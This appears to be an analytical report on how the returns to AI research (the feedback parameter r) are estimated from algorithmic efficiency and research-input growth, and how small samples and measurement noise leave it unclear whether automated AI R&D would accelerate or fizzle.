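# Small samples and measurement noise in estimates of returns to AI research

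## The feedback parameter and the two data series behind it

Economists use the returns to research effort, written r, to describe how much a technology improves as people put more work into improving it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence have adopted the measure because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, an AI company, AI carried out 1% of research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms, according to figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If that share reached 100%, better AI would amount to a larger and better research workforce, which would in turn produce better AI. Progress could then speed up with each round, or it could fade because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the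 last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". In the simplest model, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, and most published ranges for r include values on both sides.

### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates of r for AI rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

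(1/A) dA/dt = theta A^(-beta) I^lambda

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's performance with half the computation, A has doubled. I is research input, the effort that goes into improving algorithms, and theta is a constant that sets the scale.

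The exponent beta measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If beta is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. If beta is 0, past discoveries don't affect the pace of new ones. The exponent lambda measures the returns to adding effort at one moment. If lambda is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists often expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If lambda is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41%.

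The feedback parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = lambda/beta. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that when research input doubles, efficiency ends up multiplied by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. If A measures how cheaply a given AI system runs, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, I = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the Jones law gives

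(1/A) dA/dt = theta k^lambda A^(lambda - beta)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the sign of lambda - beta. If lambda is larger, the growth rate rises as A rises. If beta is larger, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress slows but never stops. If they are equal, A grows at a constant rate. Since r is lambda divided by beta, and both are positive, the dividing line is r = 1.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which growth accelerates. They average central estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives lambda = 1.40 and beta = 1.01, so the exponent on A is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress reaches ten times its initial pace after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly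 17 months. At that point, progress that would have taken a year at the initial pace would take about five weeks.

Small changes in the exponents would reverse the result. With beta still at 1.01 but lambda at 0.90, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last. In the accelerating case, an endless series of ever-shorter doublings would be complete in about 19 months, making A infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits rule this out and that r must eventually fall below 1, so the example describes the start of an acceleration but is a poor guide to where it would end.

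Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use the efficiency of training, which yields more capable systems rather than more copies of the same system. Keeping I proportional to A therefore assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in line with those gains, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Research also uses computation for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a model in which labor can partly replace experimental computation. When computation accounts for two thirds of research input, they find that the relevant parameter is only a third of lambda/beta, so lambda/beta would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated. The statistical difficulties in measuring lambda/beta are the same wherever the threshold lies.

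### From exponents to growth rates

Nobody observes lambda or beta directly. The simplest way to estimate r avoids them by assuming balanced growth, a period in which efficiency and research input each grow at a constant rate. Call these rates g_A and g_I. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = lambda g_I - beta g_A

Under balanced growth g_A does not change, so the left-hand side is zero. Then lambda g_I = beta g_A, and

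r = lambda/beta = g_A/g_I

The feedback parameter r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so calculating it requires only two numbers. If efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and research input grows at 0.8 a year, r is 1.25.

When growth is not balanced, the same equation shows that the ratio understates r if efficiency gains are speeding up, because lambda g_I then exceeds beta g_A, and overstates r if they are slowing down. The size of the error is the yearly proportional change in g_A divided by beta g_I. With beta at 1 and research input growing at 0.7 a year, the ratio is about 0.14 too low if g_A rises by 10% a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have marked such an acceleration in AI. The error can be much larger. For a computer chess program, Erdil and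 colleagues found that the ratio was almost three times as high as an estimate fitted to the full series.

A second drawback of balanced growth is that it lets us estimate only the ratio of lambda to beta, since any pair with the same ratio fits equally well. The speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between them, which equals beta (r - 1). If r is about 1.39, as in the example above, but beta is 0.5, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 32 months instead of 17. It is therefore easier to estimate whether progress will accelerate than how quickly. Ho and Whitfill, whose exponents went into the 17-month figure, warn that the individual exponents are hard to estimate from the data. They regard a lambda above 1 as unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace.

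### Converting halving times

Studies of AI efficiency often report a halving time, the time in which the computation needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The growth-rate ratio needs a continuous growth rate, which is

g = ln 2 / halving time in years

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months, or two thirds of a year, with a wide interval. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the growth rate is 0.693/0.667, or about 1.04 a year. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of e^1.04, or about 2.8, each year.

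A 2.8-fold annual rise in efficiency is an increase of 180%, or a continuous growth rate of 1.04. When growth is this fast, dividing one percentage increase by another gives the wrong r. If research input doubled each year while efficiency rose 2.8-fold, dividing the percentages would give 1.8, whereas dividing the continuous rates, 1.04 by 0.69, gives the correct value of 1.5.

The table applies the conversion to five fields. The language model figures come from Ho and colleagues, and the rest come from the collection in Erdil and colleagues.

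| Field | Halving time | Growth rate g (per year) | Yearly factor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 8 months | 1.04 | 2.8 | 2012–2023 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.92 | 2.5 | 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 0.76 | 2.1 | 2015–2019 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1998–2018 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its row measures the number of trials needed rather than the computation. SAT solvers are programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming is a standard optimization method. The figures vary in quality. The SAT solver figure combines a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

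### What the two series contain

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from each AI model's training computation, performance and release date. Anson Ho distinguishes two ways of doing this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One is to pick a level of performance, find the AI models that reached it and measure how fast the computation they needed fell over time. The other is to fit a statistical model to data from all the AI models at once.

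Ho and colleagues mainly took the second route. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on standard collections of text, of which about 231 had enough information to use. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of text it trained on. They then let both quantities count for more each year, as if a parameter in 2023 were worth several in 2012. The growth rate of efficiency is the sum of these two yearly gains. Efficiency is therefore the part of better performance that larger models and more data do not explain, so errors in the recorded model size or amount of data affect the efficiency estimate. The method also assumes a constant rate of improvement, so hundreds of models yield a single average growth rate for the whole period.

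Research input also needs a proxy. For whole fields, Erdil and colleagues count the different people who wrote papers on a subject, using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. For companies, researchers can use staff numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, a continuous rate between 0.69 and 1.10. That range alone leaves r loosely determined. If efficiency triples each year, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.6 at the low end of staff growth and 1.0 at the high end.

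Spending, a third proxy, covers computation as well as people, but its growth must be adjusted for price changes. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, where computation gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. An alternative is to average the growth rates of the separate inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year and its computation at 1.3 from 2022 to 2025. A weight of two thirds on computation gives research input growth of about 1.15 a year.

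These records are short. The efficiency estimates span eleven years for language models, ten for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning, and the company figures span about three. The Jones law has three unknown constants, so fitting it requires growth rates from at least three separate periods. Erdil and colleagues put the minimum at four once the law includes even a simple term for random noise. They had only one growth rate for each of these AI fields, because the published result is a single average over all the years of data.

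### Bias, variance and intervals

An estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Suppose that the true r is 1.2 and that two methods each produce five estimates from five equally good sets of data. The first method gives 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The second gives 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. The first method has no bias, because its estimates average 1.2, but it has high variance, so any single estimate may be far off. The second has low variance, because its estimates are close together, but it has a bias of -0.3, and all its estimates are below 1 even though the true r is above 1. More data of the same kind reduces variance but does not reduce this sort of bias.

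The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the average the method would give over many repetitions. In the example, it is about 0.32 for the first method and 0.03 for the second. With independent observations, it shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as much data. AI has only one history, so researchers cannot repeat the exercise. They have to estimate the standard error from the scatter within their data and an assumption about the noise.

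A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. When errors follow a bell curve, the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 1.2 from the first method would have an interval from about 0.6 to 1.8, which is compatible with either fading or accelerating progress.

A credible interval is a range that probably contains the true value, given the data and what the researcher believed beforehand. When data are scarce, the range can depend heavily on those prior beliefs. Anson Ho gives a personal estimate of this kind in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is that the efficiency of AI training rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In continuous rates, that is 2.3 a year, with a range from 0.7 to 3.9.

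Neither kind of interval accounts for bias that the analyst has not modeled. An estimate of 0.90 from the second method would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.96, which excludes the true value of 1.2.

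## Published estimates of the feedback parameter and how many observations support them

Most published estimates of r for AI derive from the work of Erdil and colleagues, who in 2024 estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill produced new estimates for the two AI fields, added language models, and calculated a separate figure from OpenAI's staff and computation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, both published by the research nonprofit Forethought, adjusted the computer vision estimate to describe a period in which AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues set r at exactly 1.

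Each observation in the table is one measured growth rate of efficiency. The ranges for the fields studied by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill are 90% credible intervals. Forethought chose its ranges by judgment.

| Source | Field | Efficiency halving time | Input proxy | Years | Observations | r | Range | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 9 months | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Yes |
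| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 11 months | Authors | 2015–2019 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 2 years | Authors | 1997–2018 | 1 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | No |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 6.3 years | Authors | 1998–2018 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Yes |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, fixed hardware | 9 months (vision) | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1, then adjusted | – | 0.5–2 | Yes |
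| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, fixed hardware | 9 months (vision) | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 9 months | Papers | 2012–2022 | 1 | 1.2 or more | 0.73–2.09 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 11 months | Papers | 2015–2019 | 1 | 1.2 or more | 0.38–2.71 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | About 8 months | Papers | 2012–2023 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | No |
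| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | About 8 months | Staff and computation | Efficiency 2012–2023, inputs 2022–2025 | 1 | 0.96 | None | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI companies | About 8 months | Staff and computation | Efficiency 2012–2023, staff 2023–2025 | 1 | 1.00 | None | – |

Five of the seven credible intervals contain 1, as do both of Forethought's ranges. The other two credible intervals, for SAT solvers and language models, lie entirely above 1.

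The eleven rows use only five measured growth rates, three of them for AI. Four rows use the computer vision rate, three use the language model rate and two use the reinforcement learning rate. Agreement between rows that share a growth rate is weak evidence that their estimates are correct, because an error in that rate would affect all of them.

### Author counts and a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues counted computer vision authors using papers that OpenAlex labels both "computer vision" and "deep learning", but used a single label for each of the other fields. Their growth-rate ratios imply that author numbers grew at about 0.64 a year in computer vision, 0.46 in reinforcement learning, 0.08 in SAT solvers and 0.07 in linear programming.

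SAT solvers have a high r mainly because few people joined the field. Their efficiency grew much more slowly than that of computer vision, but the number of authors grew even more slowly. The efficiency figure is also the roughest of the four, and some SAT problems saw much faster or slower progress than the average. SAT solving is the only one of the four fields whose interval excludes 1.

Erdil and colleagues could not fit the Jones law directly to a single growth rate, so they used Bayesian inference, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the law's constants to produce a probability distribution for r. They had 255 efficiency observations for a chess program and 66 observations for US productivity, which were enough to fit the law without priors.

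Even when an interval contains 1, most of the probability can lie on one side of it. For computer vision, 1 falls between the 5th and 25th percentiles, so the probability that r is below 1 is between 5% and 25% under the model. The same range holds for reinforcement learning, although its interval is much wider. The split is closer to even for linear programming, which has a median of 1.08 and a 25th percentile of 0.68.

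Ho and Whitfill applied the same general method to three AI fields. Chan and colleagues reproduce the three intervals without saying which field each is for. Ho and Whitfill say the language model interval lies above 1, so it must be the one from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two fit computer vision and reinforcement learning, in the order Ho and Whitfill list the fields, and the wider one is again for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

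For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the endpoints of these newer intervals are 11% to 26% lower than those of Erdil and colleagues. This may be because the input measure was different. Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, which would lower r if the number of papers grew faster than the number of authors. But Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as a count of authors, so the cause is uncertain.

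### Adjusting for a world of automated research

In its March 2025 report, Forethought defined r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so this definition matches the one used here. Forethought gave particular weight to the computer vision estimate, which it rounded to 1.4 with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

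Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds, but warned that the assumptions behind it were questionable. Across many families of algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. US programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by around 7% a year, so Forethought put r at around 4. Dividing continuous growth rates instead gives about 3.6.

Forethought then raised its estimate by up to a factor of two for each of two reasons. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from more efficient training, and efficiency measures miss some new capabilities. Its best guess became roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered this to 0.5 to 2, without a new measurement of r, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep expanding their experiments.

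Forethought set out its adjustments one by one in August 2025:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
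| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final r is close to the starting estimate because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Small changes of opinion about those adjustments can therefore move r across 1 or well away from 1. For the first adjustment, Forethought chose a factor of 2. Small machine learning experiments had suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity had suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would have lowered the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would have raised it to about 1.5.

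The allowance for experiments matters more. Forethought reduced r by a quarter to account for them, whereas Ho and Whitfill's model implies a reduction of two thirds when computation makes up two thirds of research input. Using that reduction in Forethought's calculation, with everything else unchanged, would lower the final r to about 0.5.

Forethought obtained its range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. It spread probability evenly across that range on a log scale, which implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. Applying the same adjustments to the original computer vision interval would have given a range of about 0.7 to 2.1. Much of the width therefore reflects uncertainty about the adjustments, and Forethought chose the limits by judgment.

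A formal model can make such figures look better supported than they are. Forethought fed the range for r into a simulation with three other uncertain quantities, and found a 57% probability that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one. Forethought acknowledged that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influenced the results, and advised readers to rely on at most one significant figure. It still considered it meaningful that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, but that a thirtyfold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works. Two variants of the model led to the same broad result.

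The calculation is useful despite the valid caution about its precision. Because Forethought wrote down each adjustment, a critic can replace one and see how much the answer changes. An informal judgment that r is "probably a bit above 1" would rest on the same thin evidence and be harder to check. However, the 57% is not a measured frequency, and the simulation adds no evidence about r beyond the computer vision estimate and the adjustments.

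### Growth rates from AI companies

Author counts miss much of the work inside AI companies, where many researchers publish little. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, using growth in OpenAI's staff and computation. They estimated that research input grew at about 1.15 a year and efficiency at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. They guessed that computation accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending. Across that range, r varies only between 0.99 and 0.93, but this leaves out uncertainty in the growth rates.

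Cunningham and colleagues used a similar calculation. They took efficiency to triple each year, following Ho and colleagues, and assumed that research input also triples:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

For staff, a threefold increase is the top of the cited two- to threefold range. The figure for experimental computation relies on an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI companies do not publish the spending shares needed to weight these growth rates, but setting every rate to the same value makes the weights irrelevant.

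The calculation leaves out recent growth in the computation that companies use to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this would raise the growth rate of research input and lower r. Cunningham and colleagues left it out partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before most of that growth. But the efficiency data run from 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures cover 2023 to 2025. If efficiency gains have sped up since 2023, this mismatch makes r too low.

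Cunningham and colleagues give no interval for r, although they list several other estimates of efficiency growth. Keeping research input growth at ln 3, these would change r as follows:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Main training run | 1.00 |
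| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.10 |

The spread across these rows shows that the value of exactly 1 depends on which efficiency estimate is used, as well as on rounded growth rates. It is not a confidence interval, because the rows measure different things.

The choice of r affects the paper's main conclusion. In its model, r is one of three factors whose product must exceed 1 before AI progress can accelerate without additional people or chips. With r at 1, reaching that threshold would require research productivity to rise by about 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a rise of about 9% per point since early 2025 and conclude that AI has not reached the threshold. But if r were about 1.8, a 9% rise would be enough, and Ho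 and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is 1.9. The 9% figure is very likely too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports that AI had made them four times as productive.

### What the intervals leave out

The credible intervals cover only the uncertainty within an assumed model. For the one-observation estimates, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the Jones law holds with constant exponents, that author counts track the relevant research effort, and that the reported efficiency gain is accurate. They warn that one observation is not enough to test whether the model fits, and that the intervals have little value if the model is wrong. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions should expect the true r to fall outside a 90% interval more than 10% of the time.

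The computer vision estimate of 1.44 uses a halving time of 9 months, but OpenAI found one of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which, as Forethought points out, excludes gains that appear only at larger scales. If efficiency growth were slower by the same proportion and author growth were unchanged, r would fall from 1.44 to 0.81. This is just below the published 90% interval, which doesn't include uncertainty about how to measure efficiency.

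Chan and colleagues identify errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computation grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover, so some apparent gains from better algorithms may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind most language models, for example, brings large efficiency gains at high levels of computation and much smaller ones at low levels. Such dependence would make the historical r too high as a guide to progress with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates omit improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low.

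## Uncertainty in measured efficiency gains

Since r is efficiency growth divided by input growth, overestimating efficiency growth by 20% makes the estimate of r 20% too high. Three published estimates of r depend on the 8-month halving time for language models, for which Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. An interval that wide would leave it unclear whether r is above 1, even with a perfect measure of research input.

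### Inferring a rate from a scaling law

Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In simplified notation, they fitted

L = c1 N^(-a) e^(-pt) + c2 D^(-b) e^(-qt)

L is the loss on a test text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, t is the date in years, and c1 and c2 are constants. The exponents a and b measure how strongly increases in model size and training text reduce the loss. The rates p and q measure how fast each part of the loss falls over time at a fixed size.

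A year of progress in using data lowers the second term as much as multiplying the training text by e^(q/b) would. The same reasoning gives e^(p/a) for parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

g_A = p/a + q/b

The central estimates in the conference version of the paper are p = -0.001, a = 0.083, q = 0.038 and b = 0.030. The ratio p/a is about -0.01 and q/b is about 1.27, so efficiency grows at about 1.25 a year and the halving time is 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues refitted this formula to many random resamples of the data and report a median halving time of 6.1 months.

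Both exponents are small, and dividing by a small, uncertain number produces a very uncertain result. The 90% interval for b runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With the other values unchanged, those limits would give halving times of 4.4 and 11.1 months. Uncertainty about how much extra data helps therefore makes it hard to tell how fast algorithms have improved.

### Why hundreds of models are not hundreds of observations

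Many of the roughly 231 usable language models came from the same papers and shared the same methods. The paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, included 14 of them. Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. Because these models also share a publication date, n of them carry about as much information about a trend over time as n/(1 + 0.45(n - 1)) independent models, so the 14 OPT models count as about two.

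In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper, which left about 180 models. If every paper had supplied three, those 180 would carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Even this figure assumes that errors in different papers are unrelated, but research groups copy each other's methods, and a single innovation such as the transformer can improve many models at once.

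Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and date on performance. A typical model from 2022 performs better than one from 2014, for example, but it is also larger. Models that were unusually large or small for their time help most in separating the two effects, and even a hundred more typical models would help little.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit using only models that were not transformers, which roughly halved the data. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from -11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time would mean that efficiency was falling, so the remaining data did not establish that algorithms had improved.

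### What changed between the two published intervals

In the abstract of their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version, published later that year, gave the same central estimate with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level should make an interval narrower, so the uncertainty appears to have increased sharply.

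Most of the difference between the preprint and conference abstracts comes from a change in which estimate they reported. Both versions of the paper contain one estimate from a single preferred formula and another that pools several formulas. The preprint's abstract reported the first, and the conference abstract reported the second. The table compares these estimates in months at the 95% level.

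| Version | Preferred formula | Pooled across formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) |
| Conference version | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) |

The intervals also widened within each column. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which moved the results by less than the original uncertainty. They also changed how they pooled the formulas. The preprint combined the ten fits that best predicted models left out of the fitting, several of which could be versions of one formula. The conference version took one fit from each formula, so disagreement between formulas had more influence.

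The pooled interval better reflects what the data can establish, because an interval from the preferred formula alone leaves out the possibility that another formula is right. The preferred formula predicted held-out models about as well as its closest rival, and Ho and colleagues chose it partly because it was simpler.

### Carrying the interval through to r

With research input growing threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the limits of the two intervals give these values:

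| Halving time | Growth rate (per year) | Yearly factor | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.16 | 64 | 3.8 |
| 5 months | 1.66 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| 14 months | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| 22 months | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.34 |

On this assumption, r equals 1 when the halving time is 7.6 months, and the pooled median is 7.5 months. The efficiency data are therefore almost no help in determining whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

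The fast end of the range is hard to believe. A 64-fold yearly gain would compound to more than 250,000-fold in three years. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the shortest halving times, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset. As a more direct check, they found later models that matched the performance of two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, with less computation. These comparisons implied halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, which would put r at 0.65 and 0.46. They need no scaling law, but they use few models and depend on which earlier model one chooses to match.

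The wide interval also casts doubt on the one AI estimate whose range lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's credible interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, spans a factor of three, while the 90% interval for the efficiency rate alone spans a factor of eleven. If their central estimate of 1.9 varied in proportion to the efficiency rate, it would range from about 0.7 to 7.6.

### Newer estimates measure different things

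Later work has produced central estimates of faster efficiency gains without narrowing the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, to estimate how much capability rises with training computation when the algorithms and data stay the same.

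Ho, Denain and colleagues divided the yearly rise in capability at fixed computation, 0.297 points, by the rise from a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation, 0.168 points. This gives a growth rate of 1.77, or about sixfold a year. The estimate is most sensitive to the divisor. The first two Llama families gave yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but the third gave twentyfold because extra computation appeared to help its models less. The researchers were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate uses 1,324 test scores but depends heavily on 12 models.

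Epoch AI lists two further estimates from 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found a threefold yearly gain, and Scher's overall judgment was twentyfold. Epoch AI also describes *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues experimentally compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gave a 2.23-fold yearly improvement.

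The next table converts these results to r, again with input growing threefold a year.

| Source | Gains covered | Yearly factor | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Main training run | 2.8 (90%: 1.5–64) | 0.95 (0.34–3.8) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, at 10^23 operations | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly main training run | 3 (95%: 2–40) | 1.0 (0.63–3.4) |
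| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly main training run | 6 (1–50 across families) | 1.6 (0–3.6) |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training | 10 (80%: 2–50) | 2.1 (0.63–3.6) |
| Scher | Mostly main training run | 20 (80%: 2–200) | 2.7 (0.63–4.8) |

Cunningham and colleagues' list has a lower minimum, 1.5-fold for small-scale training. Central rates from 1.5-fold to tenfold put r between 0.37 and 2.1, and Scher's twentyfold figure extends the range to 2.7. Part of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Anson Ho's tenfold figure includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions, and the threefold figure from 2024 does not. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training. If the two threefold gains multiply, the total is ninefold, so including post-training could by itself account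 for most of the gap between threefold and tenfold.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the scale of computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A researcher who measures progress over a decade at the largest scale would credit algorithms with the whole fourfold gain, although much of it required more computation. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for computation to grow between measurements. That would make the problem small for the companies' internal figures, but it remains serious for the long public series used to estimate r.

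Gundlach and colleagues studied the dependence on scale directly, but their experiments stopped at 10^18 operations. The 2.23-fold figure therefore relies on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000 and on the assumption that the transformer's advantage keeps growing at the same pace.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from model to model and add variance, while systematic errors change with date or size and add bias. The same mistake can be random in one dataset and systematic in another. Ho and colleagues note that differences in how researchers prepare a test text can change perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by around 10%, about as much as a year of algorithmic progress. These differences add noise if they have no trend, but they inflate the estimate of progress if researchers adopted more favorable methods over time.

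Testing conventions changed around the time of the first GPT models, when researchers began splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words. In one older model, this lowered perplexity by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. When Ho and colleagues added vocabulary size to their formula to test for this effect, the halving time moved only from 6.1 to 5.5 months. Changes in testing conventions therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the measured gain.

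The treatment of repeated training text made a larger difference. Some models were trained on the same text hundreds of times, and each repetition helps less than the last. Ho and colleagues allowed for this and found a halving time of 3.4 months when they dropped the roughly 100 models with no record of how often their text was repeated. They found 5.8 months when they assumed that those models were trained on their text only once. With threefold input growth, r would be 2.2 for the shorter halving time and 1.3 for the longer one. The intervals overlap heavily, but the choice of how to handle the missing records has nothing to do with how fast algorithms improved.

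### Selection in which models get more computation

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given date. In practice some developers are ahead of others, and they may choose how much data and computation to use based on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how such choices distort the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

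If developers with better algorithms also use more data, their models perform well for both reasons. The fit includes data but not algorithm quality, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if developers with better algorithms choose to match their rivals with less data. Both are plausible, so Whitfill does not commit to a direction for the bias.

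In a simplified version with data as the only input, the bias in a large sample is

bias = -(g + s) c/(v + c)

The true growth rate of efficiency is g, and the growth rate of training data is s. The variance of the logarithm of data size across models, after removing the time trend, is v, and the covariance between that logarithm and a developer's hidden advantage is c. If g and s are both 1.0, the measured rate is 1.5 when c is -0.2v and 0.67 when c is +0.2v. With threefold input growth, the same true progress would give an r of 1.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

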